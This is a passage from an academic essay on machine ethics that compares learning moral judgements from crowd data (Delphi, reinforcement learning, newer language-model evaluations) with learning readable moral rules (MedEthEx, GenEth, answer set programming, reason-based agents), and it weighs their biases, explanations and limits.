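Moving the negation might give Singh's program a better proof that lying is wrong, but it would not help with the many situations that nobody has written up as a maxim with the assumptions a proof needs. Supporters of learning begin their case with these situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, gives the example of "lying to protect my loved one's feelings". Most people accept that it is wrong to lie and wrong to hurt the people they love, and a logician could easily write down either norm. The two norms conflict here, and nobody has recorded which one gives way for which lies, so a moral theory containing only these norms reaches no verdict and has no judgement to explain. People judge such cases every day, usually without much trouble, and a program that learned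 from enough of their judgements might manage it too.

Adding exceptions to moral rules by hand looks unpromising. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) describes a designer who starts with "thou shall not kill" and then has to add exceptions for killing a spider in the house, killing in self-defence and killing time. The last exception has nothing to do with morality, but a program that takes ordinary English as input needs it as much as the others.

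### Reasons that change with the case

Some philosophers think the list of exceptions has no end. Moral particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, hold that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing in another, or count against it. In Dancy's example, someone who has borrowed a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it, but on learning that the friend stole it from a library, no longer has any reason to give it back to the friend. A rule-writer can add a clause about stolen goods, but Dancy would expect the rule to fail in further cases, and he denies that good moral judgement depends on having such clauses.

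Dancy also suggested that neural networks could show how someone might learn morality without principles. In 2006 Marcello Guarini tried this with a small network, training it on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network could then classify new cases without having been given a moral rule. Guarini concluded that some classification may be possible without consulting principles, but that principles best explain reclassification, where a person changes an earlier verdict. This is awkward for particularists, because a borrower who disputes a verdict is asking for the case to be reclassified.

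The case for learning holds even if particularism is false, as long as nobody can write out all the moral rules, as with the grammar of a native language. Jiang and colleagues take roughly this view, calling the rules behind human moral judgement "still largely mysterious". If such rules exist, a program might be able to recover them in readable form, which is the aim of separate work on rule learning.

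### A textbook of 1.7 million judgements

Delphi is the best-known test of whether machines can learn moral judgement from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) reports that its public demo drew more than four million queries. The 2025 version of the study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, adds comparisons with newer models and introduces a variant of Delphi that uses explicit rules.

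Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They assembled it from existing datasets of judgements by crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. The largest dataset supplied about 1.5 million items, many based on rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Software turned these rules into questions and answers. It also reversed each rule ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") and paired the reversed version with an answer that rejects it.

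The base model was T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. It went through extra training on common-sense questions before it saw any moral ones, because judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin takes some knowledge of electricity. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, give a formal description of the last stage. Each training item is a pair of a situation sₙ and a judgement jₙ, and training presumably looks for the model that makes

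Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

as large as possible. The model should, in other words, give a high probability to what people actually wrote about each situation.

Delphi's answers agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of items it had not seen, while GPT-3, the leading language model when Delphi came out, scored 60.2%. This comparison somewhat overstates Delphi's advantage, since GPT-3 scored 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and GPT-4 later scored 79.5% without any. The 92.8% also appears to come from 1,000 items on which three crowdworkers voted on whether Delphi's answer was plausible, a more lenient test than matching a recorded label.

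The individual examples are more persuasive than the score. Delphi judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It judged throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meat ball rude. Nobody had written rules for these cases. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with added context of this kind. Whenever the context shifted people's judgement, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also shifted by the right amount.

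Delphi already reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000. Much of its skill probably came from the text and common-sense questions that the base model had already learned from, which complicates the idea of a moral textbook.

### Half of Rawls's method

Jiang and colleagues also favour learning from examples because it leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views. Researchers who write a top-down system have to decide which principles deserve consideration at all. They can leave more of that decision to other people by collecting many people's judgements on simple, familiar cases, though Jiang and colleagues concede that some value-laden choices remain.

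They find a precedent in John Rawls, who outlined a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. As they summarise it, a philosopher would ask a variety of people about a variety of moral cases and look for common patterns in their answers. Rawls had no practical way to do this, but crowdsourcing and neural networks now provide one.

Delphi differs from Rawls's proposal in two ways. Rawls wanted the considered judgements of people who were informed, reasonable and able to sympathise with others, whereas Delphi learned from whichever crowdworkers took the job. He also wanted those judgements to yield stated principles from which any competent person could work out the same verdicts. The patterns Delphi learned are spread over 11 billion parameters, and asking it for the principle behind a verdict only produces another verdict.

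By 1971 Rawls had added a second half to the method, and the full method is now known as reflective equilibrium. People revise principles that clash with their firmest judgements, and they also give up judgements that clash with well-supported principles, until the two fit together. This protects against prejudices that most of the judges share. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi provides only the judgements and would need principles from elsewhere.

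### Genocide that creates jobs

Delphi makes some mistakes that people rarely make. Besides the genocide that made everyone happy, Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Such trade-offs were scarce in the Norm Bank, perhaps because people seldom need to write down that genocide is wrong whatever its benefits. Delphi may also have applied the pattern that worked in the bear example, where a good purpose makes a bad act acceptable.

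Fraser and colleagues looked for more systematic faults by adapting psychologists' questionnaires about morality. Delphi's answers were against every statement that harming some people can be right for the greater good. Yet it returned "it's ok" for pulling a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one worker instead of five. It gave one answer on whether an act that follows religious tradition can be wrong, and the opposite answer for an act that follows scripture. It also classed 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Overall, the answers resembled the known moral views of young, educated, liberal Westerners, who probably supplied most of the training judgements. This seems to be a faithful explanation as far as it goes, and it helps explain the general drift of Delphi's verdicts, but a borrower couldn't learn from it what was wrong with a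 particular promise.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied 1.3% of them, most often for poor people, homeless people and people from regions in conflict. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the denials may therefore have been descriptions of the world rather than moral judgements, and a reader can't tell which from a one-line answer.

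Two variants of Delphi are meant to fix these faults. The training data for Delphi+ also includes about 78,000 queries from the public demo, many about gender, race and other identities, with the model's answers corrected by annotators. This cut the rate of denied rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The second variant, DelphiHYBRID, adds written rules. Given a query, it breaks the event into parts, generates paraphrases, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It then adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and marks the pairs of verdicts that conflict. To decide which verdicts to keep, it maximises

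Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i, and wᵢ is that verdict's weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two verdicts. A majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

Dropping a verdict therefore lowers the score by that verdict's weight and raises it by one point for each kept verdict that it conflicts with. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and a rule's verdict has a weight of 1. Dropping one of these Delphi verdicts raises the score only if it conflicts with more than three kept verdicts, so the rules have to outnumber the model to override it. Delphi's verdict was neutral for "mass genocide for greater good" but negative for the paraphrase "mass genocide in the name of the greater good". DelphiHYBRID's final answer was negative.

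Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. People can inspect the conflicts and change a rule they disagree with, which is more than Delphi alone allows. But they still mostly see Delphi's unexplained verdicts, and the rule against killing depends on another learned model to infer that an event involves killing.

### From predicting judgements to making them

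Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, not only to its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, a model of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a program prescribes what ought to be done when it returns "it's wrong" for any situation a user types in. Delphi merges annotators' views into one answer about a case that none of them has seen, whereas a survey of moral opinion would report who holds which view.

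The merging also causes problems. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, and the average came very close because the ox had a true weight and the errors cancelled out. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality this way. Majorities in parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma people, and a model that learned from these majorities could repeat those views as moral verdicts. Researchers who describe people's moral views should expect to find disagreement, but a guide to action can't both forbid and permit the same act.

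Majorities can also contradict themselves. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise this problem in *Beyond Verdicts* against using pooled judgements as a standard. Suppose three annotators agree that the borrower's promise was wrong if and only if it both deceived the lender and caused the lender a loss. The first thinks it did both, the second thinks it only deceived the lender, and the third thinks it only caused a loss. Two of the three then think the promise deceived the lender, and two think it caused a loss, but two also think it was not wrong.

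The critique's point about accountability is the most relevant to explanation. Moral views change through argument, as they did over slavery, and to argue about a norm people must be able to see it and question someone who is responsible for it. A crowdworker could defend a judgement if asked, but Delphi combines many crowdworkers' judgements into new ones that none of them made and nobody has to defend.

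Jiang and colleagues reply that they released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, without endorsing it, and they write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to serve as an authority on everyday decisions. They cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds a good deal of moral agreement across societies. They also argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, for instance when screening job applicants, and that regulation and human supervision can't catch everything. They have also changed their wording slightly. In the earlier paper, they write that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, and in the 2025 paper, that its predictions match crowdworkers' labels.

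The first reply is reasonable for Delphi as a research instrument, but weaker for the applications that the same papers present as successes. Researchers have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game and to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator. In these systems, a prediction of American crowdworkers' judgements determines what another program does, so Delphi's role is hard to call merely descriptive.

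### Does a written axiom do better?

This dispute rests on an objection usually traced to David Hume, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. If a million people judge an act wrong, that is a fact about those people, and it does not by itself show that the act is wrong. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a related point about the word "values", which can mean what people prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. We come to know the two in different ways, and a dataset of judgements seems closer to what people prefer.

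The objection looks like a clear win for logic until both verdicts on the loan are set out as arguments. Delphi's would be:

1. Most annotators would judge the false promise wrong.
2. Whatever most annotators would judge wrong is wrong.
3. So the false promise is wrong.

This is valid, and it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because line 2 is already a moral claim. The trouble with line 2 is that it is false, as the hostility to Roma people shows, and that someone can use Delphi without ever noticing that they rely on it. The Kantian argument has the same form:

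1. The borrower's maxim would defeat its own goal if everyone acted on it.
2. Acting on a maxim of that kind is prohibited.
3. So the false promise is prohibited.

Here too the moral content enters at line 2. Singh's countermodel confirmed that the deontic logic does not imply this line, so it had to come from outside the logic. If the borrower asks why anyone should accept it, replying that Kant believed it only reports a fact about Kant, which does not create an obligation any more than a survey result does. Gewirth tried to do better by starting from what every agent must accept, but that proof also rests on axioms that people dispute.

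So an axiom avoids the objection only in that its author has openly assumed an "ought". Philosophers also often defend their axioms by appealing to judgements about cases. For example, one reason to prefer Korsgaard's reading of Kant to the older one is that it condemns the mother who kills her crying children. Delphi learned from the same kind of evidence, except that the philosophers' judgements come from a few people who had thought about the case for a long time. A supporter of learning can also weaken Delphi's second line to the claim that widespread judgements are some evidence of what is wrong, which is much easier to believe.

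Logic's remaining advantage is that the borrower can find the moral assumption and argue with it. Delphi's designers could also publish their moral assumption in one sentence, but it would be the same for every verdict and would not identify what about the loan determined this one.

### Raising a machine instead of surveying people

Delphi learned from descriptions of acts and never had to perform them. In *Implementing machine ethics*, Kaas (2022) argues that the best way to make machines ethical is to train them by reinforcement learning. In this method a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A household robot might gain reward when people welcome its help and lose some when it gets in their way. In the chapter *Raising Ethical Machines*, Kaas argues that all top-down approaches are fundamentally limited and that reinforcement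 learning does not share their problems. The idea has some appeal if particularists are right, since the robot could learn from each case without anyone stating a principle.

Learning from examples also resembles Aristotle's account of moral education, in which people become virtuous through practice and habit. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) draws this comparison and suggests that learning systems fit virtue ethics better than they fit ethics based on duties or on calculating consequences. In a doctoral thesis, Stenseke also argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up and proposes a framework based on virtue.

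The comparison with upbringing leaves out where the reward comes from. A designer who subtracts ten points for every broken promise has given the system a rule against breaking promises, written as a number. *The Virtuous Machine* acknowledges that reinforcement learning becomes a hybrid once one counts the source of the reward. If the reward comes from people's reactions, or from a model such as Delphi, the objections to learning from a crowd apply again. Kaas does not claim that machines raised this way would be moral agents like people. They would still lack people's normative commitments, and Kaas warns of moral complacency if people stop paying attention to what machines do.

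A reward is also less helpful than a labelled example to someone who wants an explanation. It shows only whether an act went well or badly, so the robot's designers may not know which feature of the act the robot learned to avoid.

### What newer models and tests add

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) found that language models may need much less explicit moral teaching than GPT-3's poor score seemed to suggest when Delphi came out. They worked with four base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to respond to people. Their method uses no human labels. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another.

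On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, the labels found in this way agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model, a higher rate than for chatbots that had received further training. On a separate benchmark, the accuracy of one small model, Mistral 7B, rose from 67% to 96% for common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% for questions about which outcome is more pleasant. The models' answers also denied people's human rights less often, in 4.1% of cases, compared with about 10% for the chatbots.

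This strengthens the practical case for learning, because collecting judgements is expensive and crowdworkers are a narrow group. The process still depends on people's opinions, but they now come from the people who wrote the base models' training text instead of from crowdworkers, and nobody knows much about who those writers were. Alizadeh and colleagues still measure success by agreement with human labels.

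Most other tests do the same. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers, published from 2020 to 2025, that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers test the models' verdicts, and 75% compare the verdicts with some supposedly correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues think that no such answer is available for most difficult questions, because reasonable people disagree. They would prefer to test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes when it is wrong. Only 39% of the papers assess the quality of a model's reasoning, and none checks whether the model reached its verdict for the reasons it stated.

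People seem to like the reasons language models give. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. Delphi gave only verdicts, so it could not have competed with a columnist in this way. The old view that logic gives reasons and learned models don't is therefore no longer true of the models people use.

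In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six language models and a group of lay people to pick out what mattered morally in a case, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion, and identify missing information. Nearly 600 raters then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 cases from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. Its margins were modest, and the largest, in picking out what mattered, works out to winning about 58% of comparisons.

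Published cases usually leave out most irrelevant detail, so their writers have already done part of the work of finding the morally relevant facts. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases that buried those facts among other details. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at finding them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won only about 41% of comparisons. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. The problem with the tests is likely to last longer, since a high score on cases with little irrelevant detail shows little about how a model would handle cases with more. This problem also weakens the original argument for learning, that learned systems can cope with context nobody has written down.

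The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers. Raters did not prefer these to the lay people's answers on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at the tasks than anyone else, or the raters may have been unable to recognise better moral reasoning. If the raters could not recognise it, their high ratings of GPT-4o's advice are weak evidence that its reasons were good.

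## The case for learning rules that people can read

Raters who compare language models' moral reasons see only the text, which may have little to do with how a model reached its verdict. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by having a program learn moral principles and store them in a form that people can read. They think there is no need to choose between logic and learning. Their programs learn from cases, as Delphi did, but a critic can go through the learned principles line by line, as with a theory in Isabelle. Rudin likewise advises building interpretable models.

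The main technique is inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The learner receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples, then searches for rules that cover all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

### Four patients who refuse treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, used this technique to build MedEthEx, a program that advises on one medical dilemma. A doctor recommends a treatment and a competent adult patient refuses it. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

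The program is based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which can be overridden by a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and they want a procedure that a program can learn from ethicists' verdicts.

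The three duties that matter here are avoiding harm to the patient, doing the patient good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A person scores each act on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous, meaning the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure and things like irrational fear. Otherwise, accepting it scores +1.

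MedEthEx learned from four cases:

1. A patient with long-standing religious objections to medication refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly prevent death. The doctor should accept.
2. A patient who has heard false rumours refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus. The doctor should accept.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, believing against all the evidence that there is no cancer. The doctor should try again.
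4. A patient refuses simple, safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because of depression that the growth itself has caused. The doctor should try again.

The next step is to subtract the wrong act's scores from the right act's. In the antibiotic case, the scores are (−2, −2, +2) for accepting, which is the right act, and (+2, +2, −1) for trying again, so the difference is (−4, −4, +3). A positive number means the right act scores higher on that duty.

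| Case | Right act | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

These rows are the positive examples. Reversing every sign puts the wrong act in place of the right one and gives the negative examples: (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

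The simpler method of giving each duty a weight and choosing the act with the higher total cannot fit these cases with positive weights. If the weights are h for avoiding harm, g for doing good and a for autonomy, the cancer case requires h + g > a and the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + g). Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible.

MedEthEx therefore learns lower bounds on the differences. It starts from a rule on which any act is preferable to any other, so the rule covers all the negative examples too. It then raises the bounds until no negative example fits, and adds a new clause for any positive example that this leaves out. For the antibiotic case, it is enough to require an autonomy difference of at least 3, because no negative example has more than 2. The virus case doesn't meet that bound and needs its own clause. There, a bound of −1 on avoiding harm removes (−2, −2,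 2), a bound of −3 on doing good removes (0, −4, 2), and a bound of −1 on autonomy removes the other two. The remaining cases work in the same way. In the finished rule, one act is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses is true of the differences:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- avoiding harm ≥ −1, doing good ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- avoiding harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- doing good ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

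In plain English, the doctor should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause the patient some harm or deprive them of a great deal of good. The dilemma allows 18 combinations of scores, and the rule gives exactly one verdict for each. The doctor should accept the refusal in 11 of them and try again in the other 7.

Anderson and colleagues think this result supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. The support seems weaker than they suggest. In the only training case where a risk of harm counted in favour of trying again, the cancer case, the patient also stood to lose some good. The learner dropped the condition about doing good because it is biased towards clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, so the claim that harm alone is enough comes partly from that bias. A reader can at least discover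 this by comparing four clauses with four cases.

### GenEth and the five ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma between two acts. The program starts with no features or duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and the degree to which each is present, and picks the preferable act. GenEth then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name another feature or use a finer scale. Delphi's crowdworkers never had to explain in this way why they judged two similar cases differently.

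In one example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. The input is six cases, scored on five duties. In one case the driver is speeding towards a hospital with a passenger, and the car should not interfere. In another the driver has not begun to brake for a person in the road, and it should. From these cases GenEth learned that one act is preferable to another if at least one of the following is true:

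- it is better by at least 1 at staying in lane
- it is better by at least 1 at preventing a collision
- it is better by at least 1 at preventing harm to people
- it is better by at least 1 at keeping to the speed limit, and worse by no more than 1 at preventing harm
- it is worse by no more than 1 at staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm

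GenEth can explain a choice by reporting how the two acts compared on each feature and citing the principle, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause of the principle can be traced to the cases that produced it. If the car takes over from someone driving far too fast for no good reason, the explanation can cite the clause about the speed limit and the training case behind it. This explanation is faithful because that clause determined the choice.

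A clause justifies a decision only if the clause is a good one, and the clause about staying in lane is not. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control, stay in lane and hit the pedestrian. The clause about lanes makes taking control preferable, and the clause about harm makes leaving the driver alone preferable. Each act is therefore preferable to the other, which in GenEth's terms makes them equally preferable. None of the six cases set staying in lane against someone's safety, so the learner could fit them without qualifying the clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are few and expect further cases to refine the principle. Anyone can find the mistake in the first line of the rule, whereas Delphi has no such line to correct.

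To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%). All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Refusals of treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma, caused the most disagreement.

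The test was easier than these figures suggest, because GenEth had learned from 60% of the cases in it, including six of the eight about driving. For those cases, agreement shows that other ethicists shared the original verdicts, but not that the rule works on new cases. The ethicists also gave only verdicts, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the clauses.

### Rules that allow exceptions

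Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubt that anyone can really grade duties from −2 to 2. Their program learns from plain facts about a case, and it writes its rules in answer set programming, a logic language designed for rules with exceptions. In classical logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. In this language it can, which suits examples like Dancy's borrowed book:

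return(X) ← borrowed(X), not stolen(X)

Under the rule, the borrower should return X if X is borrowed and nothing indicates that it is stolen. Once the borrower learns that X is stolen and adds that fact to the program, the program no longer implies that X should be returned.

Dyoub and colleagues work on customer service, where companies have codes of ethics that ask for "honesty" or "accuracy" but do not define what these require. In their main example, an employee praises a product as environmentally friendly to a customer for whom this is irrelevant. The learner received this answer and two similar ones as unethical, and two others as acceptable. It first lists the conclusions that its rules have to produce, in this case that those three answers are unethical. It then collects the known facts about each answer as possible conditions, and finally deletes as many conditions as it can while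 still getting the examples right. After less than two seconds it returned:

unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

Under this rule, an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and is not relevant. The rule is sensible, but the five examples do not establish it. All three unethical answers were irrelevant slogans, and the two acceptable ones were relevant and not slogans, so a rule that classified every slogan as unethical would have fitted just as well. A sixth example, in which an employee uses the same slogan to answer a customer's question about pollution, would distinguish between the two rules.

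With two more scenarios, the program also learned that it is unethical to disparage a competitor, even truthfully, and to give one client information about another without authorisation. This took about nine seconds. But the learning algorithm scales poorly and has to start again from all the examples whenever someone adds a case. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) reports using a different algorithm, ILED, which can revise rules it has already learned. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021), the same approach supports an agent that evaluates conversations with customers. When none of the agent's rules fits a case, a learning module produces a new rule.

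### Learning reasons from a judge

These programs evaluate acts, but a robot also has to carry them out. Designers who use reinforcement learning usually express morality as a reward. If they subtract ten points for pushing someone off a bridge and add fifteen for saving someone from drowning, they have also decided, perhaps without noticing, that one rescue justifies one push. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) proposes an agent that learns reasons as well as rewards. The thesis builds on a framework by Kevin Baum, who co-wrote the hospital robot paper, and others.

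In the running example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and sometimes they fall into the river. The robot starts with no moral rules, so it walks past a drowning person to deliver its package. A moral judge, who might be a group of people with a stake in the system, then names the duty the robot neglected and the fact that created that duty. The robot stores this as a rule, "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and ranks it above any rules it was acting on at the time. After another correction, it adds "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off".

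The two duties conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning. Dargasz resolves such conflicts with a formal theory of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. A rule binds the robot if its fact is true, its duty is compatible with the other duties the robot has accepted, and no higher-ranked rule that applies to the situation excludes it. If the rules have no ranking, the robot can consistently accept either duty and picks one at random. If it picks the duty not to push and waits, and the judge objects, the robot then ranks rescue higher and will choose it whenever the two duties conflict.

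The learned reasons also limit what the robot may do. A duty to refrain from something, such as pushing, activates a "shield", a filter that blocks forbidden actions. A duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, switches control to a component trained for that task. "Someone was in the water" therefore accurately explains why the robot abandoned its delivery, since it would have carried on without the rescue rule. Its movements on the way to the river come from ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't produce such reasons.

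In this design, each of the judge's corrections includes the reason, so the robot never has to discover which fact about the river mattered. The judge in the prototype was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments could show that a robot can recover rules somebody has already written down, but not that it could learn from people, who are less consistent.

Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the bridge depend on how likely a push is, how much harm it would do, and whether the rescue could still succeed. A judge might reasonably correct the robot to put rescue first on one day and not pushing first on another. The published algorithm adds rankings but never removes them, so each rule would end up ranked above the other. By the thesis's definitions, each would then defeat the other, so neither duty would bind the robot when they conflict, and it could carry on delivering its package.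 One remedy is to give the robot more detailed facts, much as GenEth prompts for another feature. Horty's theory also has a version in which the ranking itself depends on reasons.

### A network small enough to take apart

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) keep the neural network but make it small. Their model is a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 104,000 parameters. They trained it on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The model matched people's choices in 77% of scenarios that were not in its training data. A slightly larger version was 0.4 percentage points more accurate, but Goel and colleagues chose the smaller one because it was easier to analyse.

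The design makes the input readable, because each unit represents a kind of character, such as a doctor or a criminal, how many there are, and which group they belong to. The choice between "said" and "promised" can't affect the model's output, because the model never receives any words. The design also builds in the moral assumption that what matters is who is affected, how many there are, and which side they are on.

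The steps between input and output can't be read in the same way, so Goel and colleagues had to probe the model much as others probe large language models. They ran 20,000 artificial scenarios and estimated that including a pregnant woman in a group made the model 12 percentage points more likely to favour that group, while including a criminal made it 10 points less likely. The bias against criminals seems to arise mostly in the first layer and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second.

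They also looked for the neurons responsible for this ranking of characters. They gave each kind of character a fixed weight, estimated from the model's behaviour, and added up the weights on each side. The model favoured the side with the higher total in 92.1% of test scenarios. A search then picked out 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the network. Disabling them lowered the agreement only to 90.8%, a loss of about 8% of the model's margin above chance. Most of the ranking must depend on something else, or the network must have backups for these neurons. So even 104,000 parameters are too many to read directly. The list of weights may be the better interpretable model, since it fits on half a page and reproduces most of the network's choices.

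Either version would be a poor justification. The model also gives less weight to homeless people, and "one of them was homeless" is no reason to let someone die. Goel and colleagues accept that the model inherits its participants' biases, and they suggest that knowing where a bias is in the network could help engineers remove it.

### What people decide before the learning starts

In all these systems, people choose what the learner can take into account. The rule for refusals of treatment depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and a person decides this before the program runs. If an ethicist regarded the religious patient's beliefs as an internal constraint and entered +1 instead of +2, the difference in favour of trying again would become (4, 4, −2), and the verdict would change. The clauses explain how the score led to the verdict, but not why religious conviction counts as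 a free choice when the cancer patient's denial does not, which is probably what the patient's family would ask.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) criticise using ethicists' intuitions as training data. Intuitions shift with morally irrelevant details, and some evidence suggests that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Hooker and Kim would derive rules from a requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent, much as Singh does. The Andersons answer that long and careful thought about ethics does produce expertise. They also expect ethicists to agree more about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another.

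Hooker and Kim also argue that scores misrepresent autonomy. If a company has an innocent manager jailed to satisfy the media, and this benefits 10,000 shareholders by one point each, a system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to condemn the act. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. This is a good objection to programs that add up scores, as an earlier system by the Andersons did. It doesn't work well against MedEthEx, whose clauses limit each duty separately. No clause permits an autonomy difference below −2, however much good the act would do.

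Where ethicists disagree, the programs have nothing to learn from. Anderson and Anderson respond that machines should not make decisions in such cases, and that GenEth can at least show whether the ethicists differ over which features are relevant, the degree to which each is present, or their relative importance. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine often can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. The car, for example, has to take control or leave the driver alone.

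### How many rules, and for how many cases

A set of rules can also become too long to read. MedEthEx needed four clauses for four cases, and GenEth needed five for six. At a similar rate, the 1.7 million judgements in the Norm Bank would produce too many clauses for anyone to read. Growth would probably slow down, since the four medical clauses already cover all 18 possible cases, and the drive to the hospital fitted the clauses GenEth had already learned. Even in a long set of rules, a person can trace one verdict by reading only the clause that produced it. But in the case of the swerving driver, someone who read only the clause about lanes would not learn that another clause favoured the opposite act.

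Some evidence suggests that learned rules can help people. The 2020 paper by Dyoub and colleagues cites an experiment in which participants could not work out a concept from the data themselves but could apply it correctly once they had the rule a program had learned. But the concept was not a moral one, and applying a rule is easier than judging whether it is a good rule, which a critic of a moral verdict has to do.

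Narrow coverage is the more serious problem. Each of the Andersons' rules handles one dilemma with two options, and only after someone has scored it. The Andersons accept this limit and expect each field, such as medicine or journalism, to need its own set of duties. A supporter of Delphi would point out that people do not bring their problems already sorted and scored.

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, suggest a way to widen coverage. They keep a readable model of how moral features combine and use a language model, GPT-4, to read the case and fill in the features. In one set of cases, a stranger offers Hank money to damage a neighbour's property without permission. The model predicts that people will find this acceptable with probability

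p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·cost)))

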